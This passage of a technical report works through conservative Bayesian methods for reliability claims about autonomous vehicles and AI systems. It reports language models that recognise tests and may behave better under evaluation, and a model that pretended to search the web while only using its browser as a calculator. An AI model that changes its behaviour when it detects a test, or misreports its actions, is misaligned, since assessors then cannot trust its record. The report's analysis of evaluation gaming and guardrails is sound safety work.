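| The system handles an input the same way in a test and in use | A language model recognises the test and behaves differently |
| The testers notice every failure | The test oracle accepts a wrong output |

### When failures come in clusters

A vehicle that enters a patch of fog may make several mistakes before it gets out. Salako and Zhao study such clusters of failures in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), using a model that Klotz published in 1973. In this model, the chance that a demand fails depends on whether the previous one failed.

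The Klotz model adds one number to the failure probability x. This is λ, the probability that the demand after a failure also fails. The overall failure probability must stay at x from one demand to the next, which fixes the chance of failure after a success. If we call that chance a, then x = xλ + (1 − x)a, so

a = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

The probability of n successes in a row is therefore

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

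When λ equals x, the previous outcome does not affect the next one, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is larger than x, failures come in clusters that average 1/(1 − λ) failures each. The next table applies the formula to a system that fails on one demand in a thousand.

| λ | Average failures per cluster | Chance of 830 demands without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 44% |
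| 0.5 | 2 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 | endless | 99.9% |

X is 0.001 in every row, but clustered failures leave long gaps in which a tester sees no failures. A cart is unlikely to have a collision in each of a hundred consecutive miles, because someone would stop it, but a classifier that labels 30 video frames a second could easily mislabel a hundred in a row.

Failures can also be more spread out than they would be by chance, for example if testers always follow a hard demand with easy ones. Then λ is below x. This hardly affects a clean record, because the chance of failure after a success can rise only from x to x/(1 − x), or from 0.001 to about 0.001001 here.

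### Putting the doubt into the prior

An assessor rarely has evidence for a particular value of λ, so Salako and Zhao ask only for the probability δ that failures cluster and the probability that they are unusually spread out. They then find the worst case over every joint prior for X and λ that fits these two probabilities.

In one of their examples, the claim is that X is at most 10⁻⁴. The assessor has a complete prior for X, a Beta(1, 10000) distribution, and gives a 5% probability to each kind of dependence. These are the results of their formula:

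| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence with the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 17% |

The worst-case prior puts the 5% probability of clustering on systems that miss the bound and have a λ of 1. The chance that such a system passes its first test can be as high as 0.9999, and if it passes that test, it passes all the others. A system that meets the bound can still fail at any time unless its X is exactly zero. So as the clean record gets longer, the clustered systems become a better explanation of it. After a million successes, the assessor is much less confident that the system meets the bound than before the first test.

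Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to the partial prior Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ. If δ is smaller than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence after n failure-free demands is approximately

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p)^n + δ(1 − p)]

The last term is new, and it does not shrink as n grows. For the cart, with θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻³, a doubt of just 1% has this effect:

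| Collision-free miles | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 1%, with the 90% on a cart that never collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 50,000 | practically 100% | 38% | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

At 830 miles the doubt lowers the confidence only slightly, but enough to take it below the claimed 95%. The cart would need about 1,010 miles to reach 95%. The confidence collapses at 100,000 miles because the worst-case prior places the favourable 90% at exactly 10⁻⁴, and a cart with that failure probability would almost certainly have had a collision by then. If the assessor can justify a belief that the system is fault-free, the confidence keeps rising, but only to a limit of θ/(θ + (1 − p)δ).

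Salako and Zhao give a more striking case, with 100,000 failure-free runs and ε = 10⁻⁵. An assessor who assumes independence can claim with 99% confidence that X is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a δ of only 0.35%, the 99% bound rises to 0.1. They call this a difference of four orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 2,100. The bound rises this much because a system with an X of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 runs without failure. If θ is 0.8, for example, the 0.35% doubt grows to about 1.2%, so the assessor cannot have 99% confidence in any small bound.

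An assessor who states the doubt openly must therefore justify another small probability, and beyond some point further success counts against the system. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor with weak prior evidence should look for better evidence before testing, because the testing may be futile.

Evidence about how long clusters last can reduce the extra test miles needed when independence is in doubt. Suppose the cart's assessor has no confidence in independence but is certain that λ is at most 0.5. The worst-case inadequate cart then starts a cluster about once in 2,000 miles, and 1,870 collision-free miles are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 830 under independence. If λ could be as high as 0.9, the inadequate cart would start a cluster only once in 10,000 miles. A cart that just meets its goal has a single collision equally often, so the assessor could not tell the two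 apart from a clean record.

A failure can also help. A system with a λ of 1 never recovers once it has failed, so a failure followed by a success rules out that value. A very long record of success after that can bring the worst-case confidence close to certainty. But if δ is at least as large as θ, isolated failures leave that confidence at zero permanently.

Salako and Muhammad apply the same idea to a classifier whose chances of a false positive and a false negative both depend on its previous result. For a claimed bound of 10⁻² and a goal of 10⁻⁴, the worst-case confidence again rises at first, but then falls towards zero if the assessor has any doubt about independence.

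The Klotz model is still simple. The outcome of each demand depends only on the outcome of the previous one, and the form of that dependence never changes, so the model cannot represent a software update or difficult conditions that return every winter.

### Why a cautious prior cannot correct a wrong likelihood

Basic CBI searches over many priors but uses a single likelihood, (1 − x)^n for a clean record. Salako and Muhammad point out that its guarantee no longer applies if the evidence or the statistical model differs from what was used in the calculation.

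Suppose the cart's collision sensor has come loose and records nothing. A very sceptical assessor, with a θ of 0.1 instead of 0.9, sees 10,000 miles without a recorded collision and calculates a worst-case confidence of 99.9% that X is at most 10⁻³. The record contains no information about collisions, so the confidence should still be 10%. A lower θ only delays the mistake, because a long enough record will produce high confidence from any θ above zero.

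Accounting for doubt about clustering instead meant giving some probability to a different likelihood, under which a bad system could pass every test. An assessor can sometimes treat the problems typical of AI in the same way, but first has to identify which part of the inference they invalidate.

### Changing inputs

When the inputs change after testing, the calculation may be right about X during the test period, but it is a mistake to apply the result to a later period with a different X. A more cautious prior on the old X does not help, because enough testing will make the assessor confident in the old value anyway. The assessor needs a belief about how the old and new X are related. For a change of city, Salako and colleagues used the belief that the new X is probably no higher than the old one.

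*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well failure rates in tests of OpenAI's models predict failure rates in use. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier chatbot, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the rates in use.

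The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations alone would have put the predictions off by a factor of no more than about 2.5.

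Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for them.

An assessor could use such comparisons to choose a safety factor. If the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in tests, then showing that the rate in use is at most p requires showing that the rate in tests is at most p/k. With k = 5, the cart would need about 7,500 collision-free miles instead of 830. With k = 10, the required bound would equal the engineering goal, and no number of collision-free miles would be enough. The factor must come from experience with similar systems. In OpenAI's case, a factor of 10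 would have been too small for at least one of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

### People who search for failures

An attacker tries many inputs, keeps the ones that cause failures and may share them, rather than drawing inputs from the operational profile. The inputs in use then depend on the failure region, which the i.i.d. model rules out. In a deterministic system, an input that causes a failure once does so every time.

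Suppose a fraction a of demands come from attackers, and the system fails on a fraction s of those. The failure probability in use is

(1 − a)X + as

If the failure probability on ordinary requests, X, is one in a million, but a fraction a = 10⁻⁴ of requests come from people with an input that always causes a failure (success probability s = 1), the overall failure probability is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the measured value. Tests with ordinary requests provide no evidence about a or s, and the prior on X includes neither, so changing that prior cannot correct the error.

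The assessor can add a separate bound, a, on the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack succeeds, a bound of p on ordinary failures becomes a bound of about p + a on all failures. This is useful if the operator can keep a small, for example by blocking accounts that make repeated attempts. It doesn't help if a single successful attack would be a disaster. In that case, the assessor needs evidence that no input within an attacker's reach can cause the failure. A proof that covers every input in a region provides this evidence for that region, however an attacker chooses the inputs. A belief that the system is fault-free may not be enough, because it covers only inputs in the operational profile.

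Many safety evaluations include attacks by the testers. If the testers find no failures, they have shown only that their search method failed, and an attacker may use a better one. Results on deliberately difficult inputs also do not give a failure rate for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with tests made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially between models, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 54% of cases, little better than chance, while the simulation was right in 92% of the same cases.

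### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

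Some sets of tests can be much easier to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records, it labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues it cited in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Models may also represent the difference without being asked about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied.

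None of this proves that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detection and a change in behaviour as separate questions. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

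Misplaced confidence arises when the model behaves better in tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of tests and never fails on those, but otherwise fails with probability x, as it would in use. The probability of n clean tests is then

[1 − (1 − r)x]^n

instead of (1 − x)^n. If r is 0.99, then 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as about 30. If r is 1, the probability is 1 for every x, and the tests provide no evidence at all.

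As with the loose sensor, a lower θ would not correct this. The assessor could instead assign a probability δ to the possibility that the model recognises every test and passes them all. This has almost the same effect as perfect clustering. With a θ of 0.9 and a δ of 5%, the worst-case confidence cannot exceed 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%, so even an endless clean record would not support a claim with 95% confidence. One failure would rule out the possibility that the model passes every test, but it might still recognise most of them.

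Another approach is to make the tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Tasks in which a model edits files and runs programs are harder to imitate, so they used another model to imitate the results of those actions and had a detector pick the real record from each pair. At first the detector mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original code and past records, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

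Bloomfield and Rushby would rather depend less on the AI component and put simpler, conventionally engineered guards around it. Such a guard cannot recognise a test unless someone builds in that ability, so its test record does not have this weakness.

### Checks and reasons to withdraw a claim

An assessor can check each requirement separately and decide beforehand which observations would end the claim.

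| Check | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|
| Look for clusters among failures and near misses | One failure makes the next much more likely, and the calculation assumed independence |
| Put known failures into the test record | The test oracle misses any of them |
| Compare the inputs in use with those in the tests | A condition that the tests hardly covered becomes common |
| Keep searching for failing inputs after release | Someone finds a serious failure that others can repeat |
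| Find out which tests the model recognises | It fails less often on those than on the others |
| Count failures in use | The count would be very unlikely if the claim were true |

The check for clusters needs near misses because a record without failures contains no direct evidence about λ. Testers can also make clusters less likely by resetting the system between demands, but the tests then represent later operation only if the system also starts afresh for each demand in use.

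Checks for evaluation awareness are easy to misread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which tried to make the model break its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model directly avoids that problem, but the comparison can go wrong if different models wrote the tests and the real conversations. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged records written by Claude models to be more like real use. They recommend taking the records of real use from the same family as the model under test.

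Failures in use are the most direct evidence of whether the tests represent later operation. If the cart's X were exactly 10⁻³, the chance of four or more collisions in its first 1,000 miles of service would be less than 2%. If the cart does have that many, the assessor should withdraw the claim and find out which requirement failed. Adding the collisions to the old record and recalculating would not be enough, because the new calculation would still rely on the 830 test miles being representative of the cart's later work.

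## Measuring how far the prior decides the answer

Even when test miles represent later driving perfectly, 95% confidence in a claim can rest mostly on what the assessor believed before the test. For fatality-free driving, the log-odds of the claim, which are zero at even odds, are the sum of a term from the prior and a term from the miles driven. In the vehicle study, an assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at log-odds of 2.197 and needs 2.944 for 95% confidence. The prior therefore supplies about three-quarters of the total, and the 69 million miles supply about a quarter.

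### Changing one input at a time

Zhao and colleagues give results for θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1. The next table applies their formula to other values, changing one input at a time from a baseline of θ = 0.9, an engineering goal ε of p/100 and a required confidence of 95%. The claimed bound p is always the rate for American drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile. Apart from the two published results, the mileages are this report's own calculations.

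| Input changed | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| None | 69 million |
| θ = 0.95 | 0 |
| θ = 0.8 | 144 million |
| θ = 0.5 | 273 million |
| θ = 0.1 | 476 million |
| ε = p/1,000 | 69 million |
| ε = p/10 | 76 million |
| ε = p/2 | 137 million |
| ε = 0.9p | 686 million |
| Required confidence 99% | 222 million |

An assessor with θ = 0.95 needs no miles, because the prior already meets the target. Anyone who is 95% sure that the rate is at most ε is at least as sure that it is at most p. At θ = 0.5 the prior barely changes the requirement, which is within 1% of the classical figure of 275 million miles.

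The engineering goal matters much less, unless it is close to the claimed bound p. Making the goal ten times stricter reduces the required mileage by less than a million miles. Raising it to half of p doubles the required mileage, and raising it to nine-tenths of p multiplies it by ten, because it is hard to tell a vehicle at 0.9p from one just above p using a clean record.

In practice, θ and ε vary together, since the same evidence supports more confidence in an easier goal. Suppose the assessor can defend 80% confidence that the rate is at most p/100 and 90% confidence that it is at most p/2. The claim requires 144 million miles with only the first statement, 137 million with only the second, and 73 million with both. Under the first statement alone, the whole 20% doubt could lie just above p. The second moves half of that doubt below p/2, where it supports the claim.

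### The floor after a fatality

The floor p_l has no effect on the result until a fatality occurs, but after one fatality it matters far more than θ. The next table repeats the exercise for the study's example of one fatality and a claimed bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, starting from θ = 0.9, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. All rows except the first are again new calculations.

| Input changed | Total miles needed, with one fatality |
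|---|---|
| None | 3.9 billion |
| θ = 0.95 | 3.7 billion |
| θ = 0.5 | 4.4 billion |
| ε = p/2 | 3.9 billion |
| Floor of 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 billion |
| Floor of 10⁻¹³ | 2.8 billion |
| Floor of 10⁻²⁰ | 6.7 billion |
| Floor of zero | no mileage is enough |

In the worst case, the favourable 90% of the prior is now at the floor, and the probability that such a good vehicle has one fatality is proportional to the floor. If the assessor lowers the floor by a factor of ten, the fatality becomes ten times less likely for a good vehicle, and the fleet needs ln(10)/p, or about 560 million, more miles to reach the same confidence. With a floor of zero, a good vehicle could not have had the fatality, so the worst-case confidence in the claim is zero however far the fleet drives.

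Before the fatality, lowering θ from 0.95 to 0.5 raised the required test distance from zero to 273 million miles. After it, the same change raises the requirement by less than a fifth. The engineering goal has no effect here, because none of the favourable probability is at ε any more.

The floor has a larger effect when there are more fatalities. In the study's case of 43 fatalities, raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ would cut the required miles from 79 billion to 56 billion.

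### What the shape of the prior contributes

In the calculations above, the assessor states θ, ε and the floor and leaves the rest of the prior open. An assessor who uses a complete prior must also choose the rest, and that choice can greatly affect the result. Each prior in the next table has 90% of its probability at ε, so they all satisfy Pr(X ≤ ε) = 0.9. They differ only in where the other 10% lies. The claimed bound is again 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and there have been no fatalities.

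| Position of the other 10% | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly between ε and 1 | 2 |
| Spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between ε and 1 | about 770 |
| Spread evenly between p and 2p | 47 million |
| All just above p | 69 million |

In the first row, a vehicle that missed its goal probably has a fatality every few miles, so two safe miles make it much less likely that the vehicle missed its goal. In the last row, a vehicle that missed its goal is almost as safe as the claim requires, so only a very long record without fatalities makes a miss much less likely.

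CBI always gives the answer in the last row, whichever curve the assessor prefers. But θ, ε and the floor determine which priors CBI considers, so changing any of them may change the answer, as the earlier tables show.

The same arithmetic shows how much the shape of a ready-made prior affects the result. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim takes 275 million fatality-free miles with the uniform prior and 176 million with the Jeffreys prior. Each prior also implies a value of θ, the probability that the vehicle meets its goal.

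| Prior | Implied θ | Miles needed with the complete prior | Miles needed if the assessor states only that θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 1 in 9 billion | 275 million | 2.4 billion |
| Jeffreys | about 7 in a million | 176 million | 1.4 billion |

An assessor who believed only that the vehicle had one chance in 9 billion of meeting its goal would need 2.4 billion miles. The uniform prior reduces this to 275 million because it spreads nearly all the remaining probability over vehicles so dangerous that they would fail within a few miles.

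The shape of the prior can still matter as data accumulate. In an earlier example, replacing the uniform prior with three statements taken from it raised the number of failure-free demands needed about tenfold. Salako and Muhammad repeated the comparison for records with failures. With one failure, the uniform prior required 9,229 demands and the three statements required 52,320. With nine failures, the totals were 46,239 and 245,460. The ratio therefore fell from about 10 with no failures to 5.7 with one, but only to 5.3 with nine.

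It stays that high because the uniform prior puts some probability near every failure rate, so the posterior can concentrate around the rate the testers observed. The three statements allow a prior with no probability near that rate. Nine failures in 245,460 demands is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the middle range, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, but the worst-case prior can put all of that range's probability at one end.

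Wilson and Wiper (2000), in *Prior Robustness in Some Common Types of Software Reliability Model*, found that how much the prior matters also depends on the statistical model. Predictions from a time-series model were sensitive to the prior even when the sample was quite large, while those from a model based on a Poisson process were not very sensitive to it.

### Reporting the whole range

Statisticians had studied classes of priors well before CBI. In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors and calculates how much the conclusion varies across the class. Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi describe the global version, which considers every prior that agrees with the information an expert has given. Bose explains in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* that the conclusion is robust if it varies little across the class.

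After 69 million fatality-free miles, confidence in the vehicle claim ranges from 95% to 100% with θ = 0.9, and from 19% to 100% with θ = 0.1. CBI gives only the lower end of each range. The upper end is always 100% because the remaining 1 − θ of prior probability might all lie between ε and p.

Salako and Muhammad use this difference to separate conservatism from robustness. An assessor who wants robustness checks whether the range is narrow, while a conservative assessor checks whether the worst value in it is acceptable. After the factory cart's 830 miles without a collision, its probability of a collision in the next mile could be anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, given 90% confidence in the goal of 10⁻⁴ and a floor of 10⁻⁶. The highest value is about 150 times the lowest, so the estimate is far from robust. But a conservative assessor would still accept it if the factory only needs a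 probability below 10⁻³.

They also describe CBI as a special case of a decision rule called Γ-maximin, where Γ stands for the class of priors. Under this rule, a regulator chooses the action whose worst expected result over those priors is best. The value of accepting the software is the uncertain chance that it survives its future demands, while the value of rejecting it is fixed at the lowest chance the regulator would tolerate. This is reasonable if rejecting the software is safe. If rejecting it also leads to deaths, for example by keeping worse drivers on the road, the regulator needs the upper end of the range as well.

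Another way to build a class of priors is to start from a complete prior and admit that part of it may be wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied classes in which another distribution can replace a fixed fraction of the prior. (Their ε is that fraction, not an engineering goal.) After 275 million fatality-free miles, the uniform prior gives 95% confidence in the vehicle claim. If any distribution may replace 10% of that prior, the confidence can be anything from less than one in a million to almost 100%.

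The lower figure arises when the replaced 10% of the prior sits just above p. A vehicle with that fatality rate has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a fatality. Under the uniform prior, the probability of that record is about 4 in a billion, because most of the fatality rates that prior allows are very high. After such a record, the replaced 10% therefore accounts for nearly all the posterior probability.

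Imprecise probability goes further and lets the assessor's beliefs be intervals. Its best-known advocate, the statistician Peter Walley, interpreted the ends of an interval as betting prices. Suppose an assessor's probability that the vehicle meets its goal runs from 0.85 to 0.95. The assessor would pay up to 85 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the vehicle meets its goal, would sell one for 95 pence or more, and would refuse to trade at prices in between. Walley held that a reasonable person with limited evidence need not have a single probability, whereas a robust Bayesian may think that the expert has one that is hard to measure.

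Salako and Muhammad suggest using such intervals in CBI. In the vehicle example, only the lower end would matter, so an interval from 0.85 to 0.95 would require 112 million miles instead of the 69 million for θ = 0.9. An assessor who declined to make any judgement would have an interval from 0 to 1 and could learn nothing from the test, because the worst-case confidence would stay at zero however many miles the vehicle drove.

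### Choosing a cautious theory after updating

CBI uses the least favourable prior, which it identifies before applying Bayes' rule. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply Bayes' rule first. They start with one complete prior over theories of how the world works, update it on the data and then take a pessimistic view by relying on a theory that is still plausible but predicts a lot of harm. They intend this for a different use, a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI system proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

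The main rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is at least as high as the true risk at every step. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. This holds even if the observations are not independent.

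The factory cart shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the assessor has a complete prior and assigns 90%, 9% and 1% to collision probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 per mile. After 830 miles without a collision, the assigned probabilities become 95.5%, 4.5% and about 3 in a million.

| Method | Estimated probability of a collision in the next mile |
|---|---|
| Average over the complete prior, after updating | 0.00014 |
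| CBI, using only the 90% statement | 0.00015 |
| Cautious theory, α = 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Cautious theory, α = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cautious theory, α = 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The choice of α changes the answer by a factor of a hundred. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability even if the true theory is the one with a prior probability of 1%, the assessor must set α below 0.0005, which gives an answer of 0.001. With α = 0.1, the answer is lower than the ordinary average.

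A simpler rule for independent data picks the theory whose posterior probability multiplied by predicted harm is largest. It would also choose 0.0001 here. Bengio and colleagues prove that this rule gives a safe bound once there are enough data, but 830 miles of data may not be enough.

They tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined each action's average reward, and a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 1, the main rule seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were few but rewards were low. The 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005. They list limiting this overcaution among the open problems.

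Unlike CBI, this method requires a complete prior, and its guarantee fails if that prior gives the true theory a probability of zero. In the cart example, a true collision probability of 0.0005 is not on the list. CBI would cover that case because it doesn't require a list. However, a guardrail cannot use a single failure probability for the whole operational profile to decide which particular action to block.

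### The charge that θ hides the judgement

A critic could object that CBI removes arbitrary choices from most of the prior but concentrates them in one number, θ. An assessor who raises θ from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces the required driving by 69 million miles, and no test could show that 0.95 was wrong. As Salako and Muhammad accept, the evidence does not determine a unique correct value, so a company that wants approval has an incentive to argue for the higher number.

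Defenders of CBI reply that every Bayesian assessment contains such a judgement, and that CBI at least makes it explicit so that others can challenge it. The uniform prior supports this reply, because it looks neutral but implies a θ of one in 9 billion, which few of its users would defend.

They also advise trying every defensible value of θ (a sensitivity analysis) to see whether the exact figure matters. The next table shows how low θ can go before confidence in the vehicle claim falls below 95%.

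| Fatality-free miles | Lowest θ that supports the claim |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.94 |
| 100 million | 0.87 |
| 200 million | 0.69 |
| 300 million | 0.43 |
| 500 million | 0.08 |

Assessors who differ only over whether θ is 0.93 or 0.95 will reach opposite decisions after 20 million miles, but even an optimist and a strong sceptic can agree after 500 million.

The assessor can also fix the amount of testing and work out what claim it supports. With 100 million fatality-free miles and θ = 0.9, the lowest bound that the assessor can claim with 95% confidence is 30% below the rate for American drivers. With θ = 0.8 it is 44% above the drivers' rate, and with θ = 0.5 it is 2.7 times the drivers' rate. Salako and Muhammad plot families of curves from which an assessor can read such results for a given amount of testing.

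The reply is convincing about openness, but openness doesn't make θ more accurate. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on θ, and after a short test it often depends almost entirely on θ. The assessor then needs either more test miles or better evidence for θ, of the kinds described earlier.

### The charge that worst-case priors are implausible

The worst-case priors for the vehicle allow only two possible fatality rates, though nobody believes that only two are possible. The priors also change with the vehicle's record, whereas an ordinary Bayesian isn't allowed to choose a prior after seeing the data. After a fatality, the favourable 90% of the prior probability moves from the goal to the floor.

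Salako and Muhammad agree that nobody could adopt such a prior in advance, because it depends on the test's result. They defend it on the grounds that the assessor's stated beliefs allow for it, and so don't rule out the doubts that someone who had held it would justifiably have after the test. An assessor who knows more can add a statement that excludes the prior, as with the strange priors for updated software.

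How much the strangeness of the worst-case prior matters depends on the record. One of the earlier priors spread the doubtful 10% evenly between p and 2p, which is not a strange assumption, since a vehicle could turn out somewhat worse than human drivers. With a clean record, that prior still required 47 million miles, compared with 69 million in the worst case.

A stronger restriction has a larger effect. Sivaganesan and Berger calculated posterior ranges for classes in which the doubtful part of the prior must have a single peak, and an assessor could impose a similar condition here. If the density of the doubtful 10% never rises as the fatality rate increases above ε, isolated spikes are excluded. The worst case then spreads the 10% evenly from ε to about four times p, and the requirement falls from 69 million miles to about 17 million. This reduction comes entirely from the added condition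 rather than from driving, so the assessor must state the condition before the test and be able to defend it.

The charge is harder to answer after a fatality. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the worst-case prior puts 90% probability on a rate of one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so that is one fatality in more than three centuries of all American driving. Most of the 3.9 billion miles required after the fatality result from placing the 90% at this rate, which hardly anyone expects a vehicle to achieve.

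The defenders' remedy applies here too, since accident statistics might justify a higher floor. Without such evidence, the assessor has to accept the larger requirement, even if the vehicle it is based on is implausible.

### Reporting the result

A reader who sees only "95% confidence" cannot tell whether it came from the road-test data or from the assessor's prior. A useful report therefore has four parts.

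1. The constraints, with the evidence for each and the range of values that informed people could defend. The assessor should fix these before the test.
2. The test evidence and the statistical model, including any doubt about independence, since none of the ranges above covers errors in the likelihood.
3. The range of results over the defensible constraints, with results from familiar complete priors for comparison.
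4. The values at which the decision changes.

The following report is for a hypothetical fleet of autonomous vehicles.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 95% confidence that the fatality rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile |
| Constraints | θ = 0.9 for a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, with 0.8 to 0.95 defensible; floor of 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Evidence | 100 million miles by one unchanged design, with no fatality; miles treated as independent |
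| Worst-case confidence | 96.4%, or between 92.2% and 98.2% over the defensible values of θ |
| Complete priors | Uniform, 66.4%; Jeffreys, 86.0% |
| The claim fails if | θ is below 0.87, the goal is weaker than 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, or there is one fatality |

The single figure of 96.4% passes the test, but the report shows that the claim fails for part of the defensible range of θ. The floor makes no difference to the decision because there have been no fatalities. With one fatality, the confidence would be at most 21%, even if the floor were raised to the engineering goal.

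The regulator can now ask the company for 44 million more fatality-free miles, after which the claim would hold for every θ from 0.8 upwards. The company could instead look for evidence that rules out values of θ below 0.87, perhaps in the service records of earlier vehicles with the same safety monitor.
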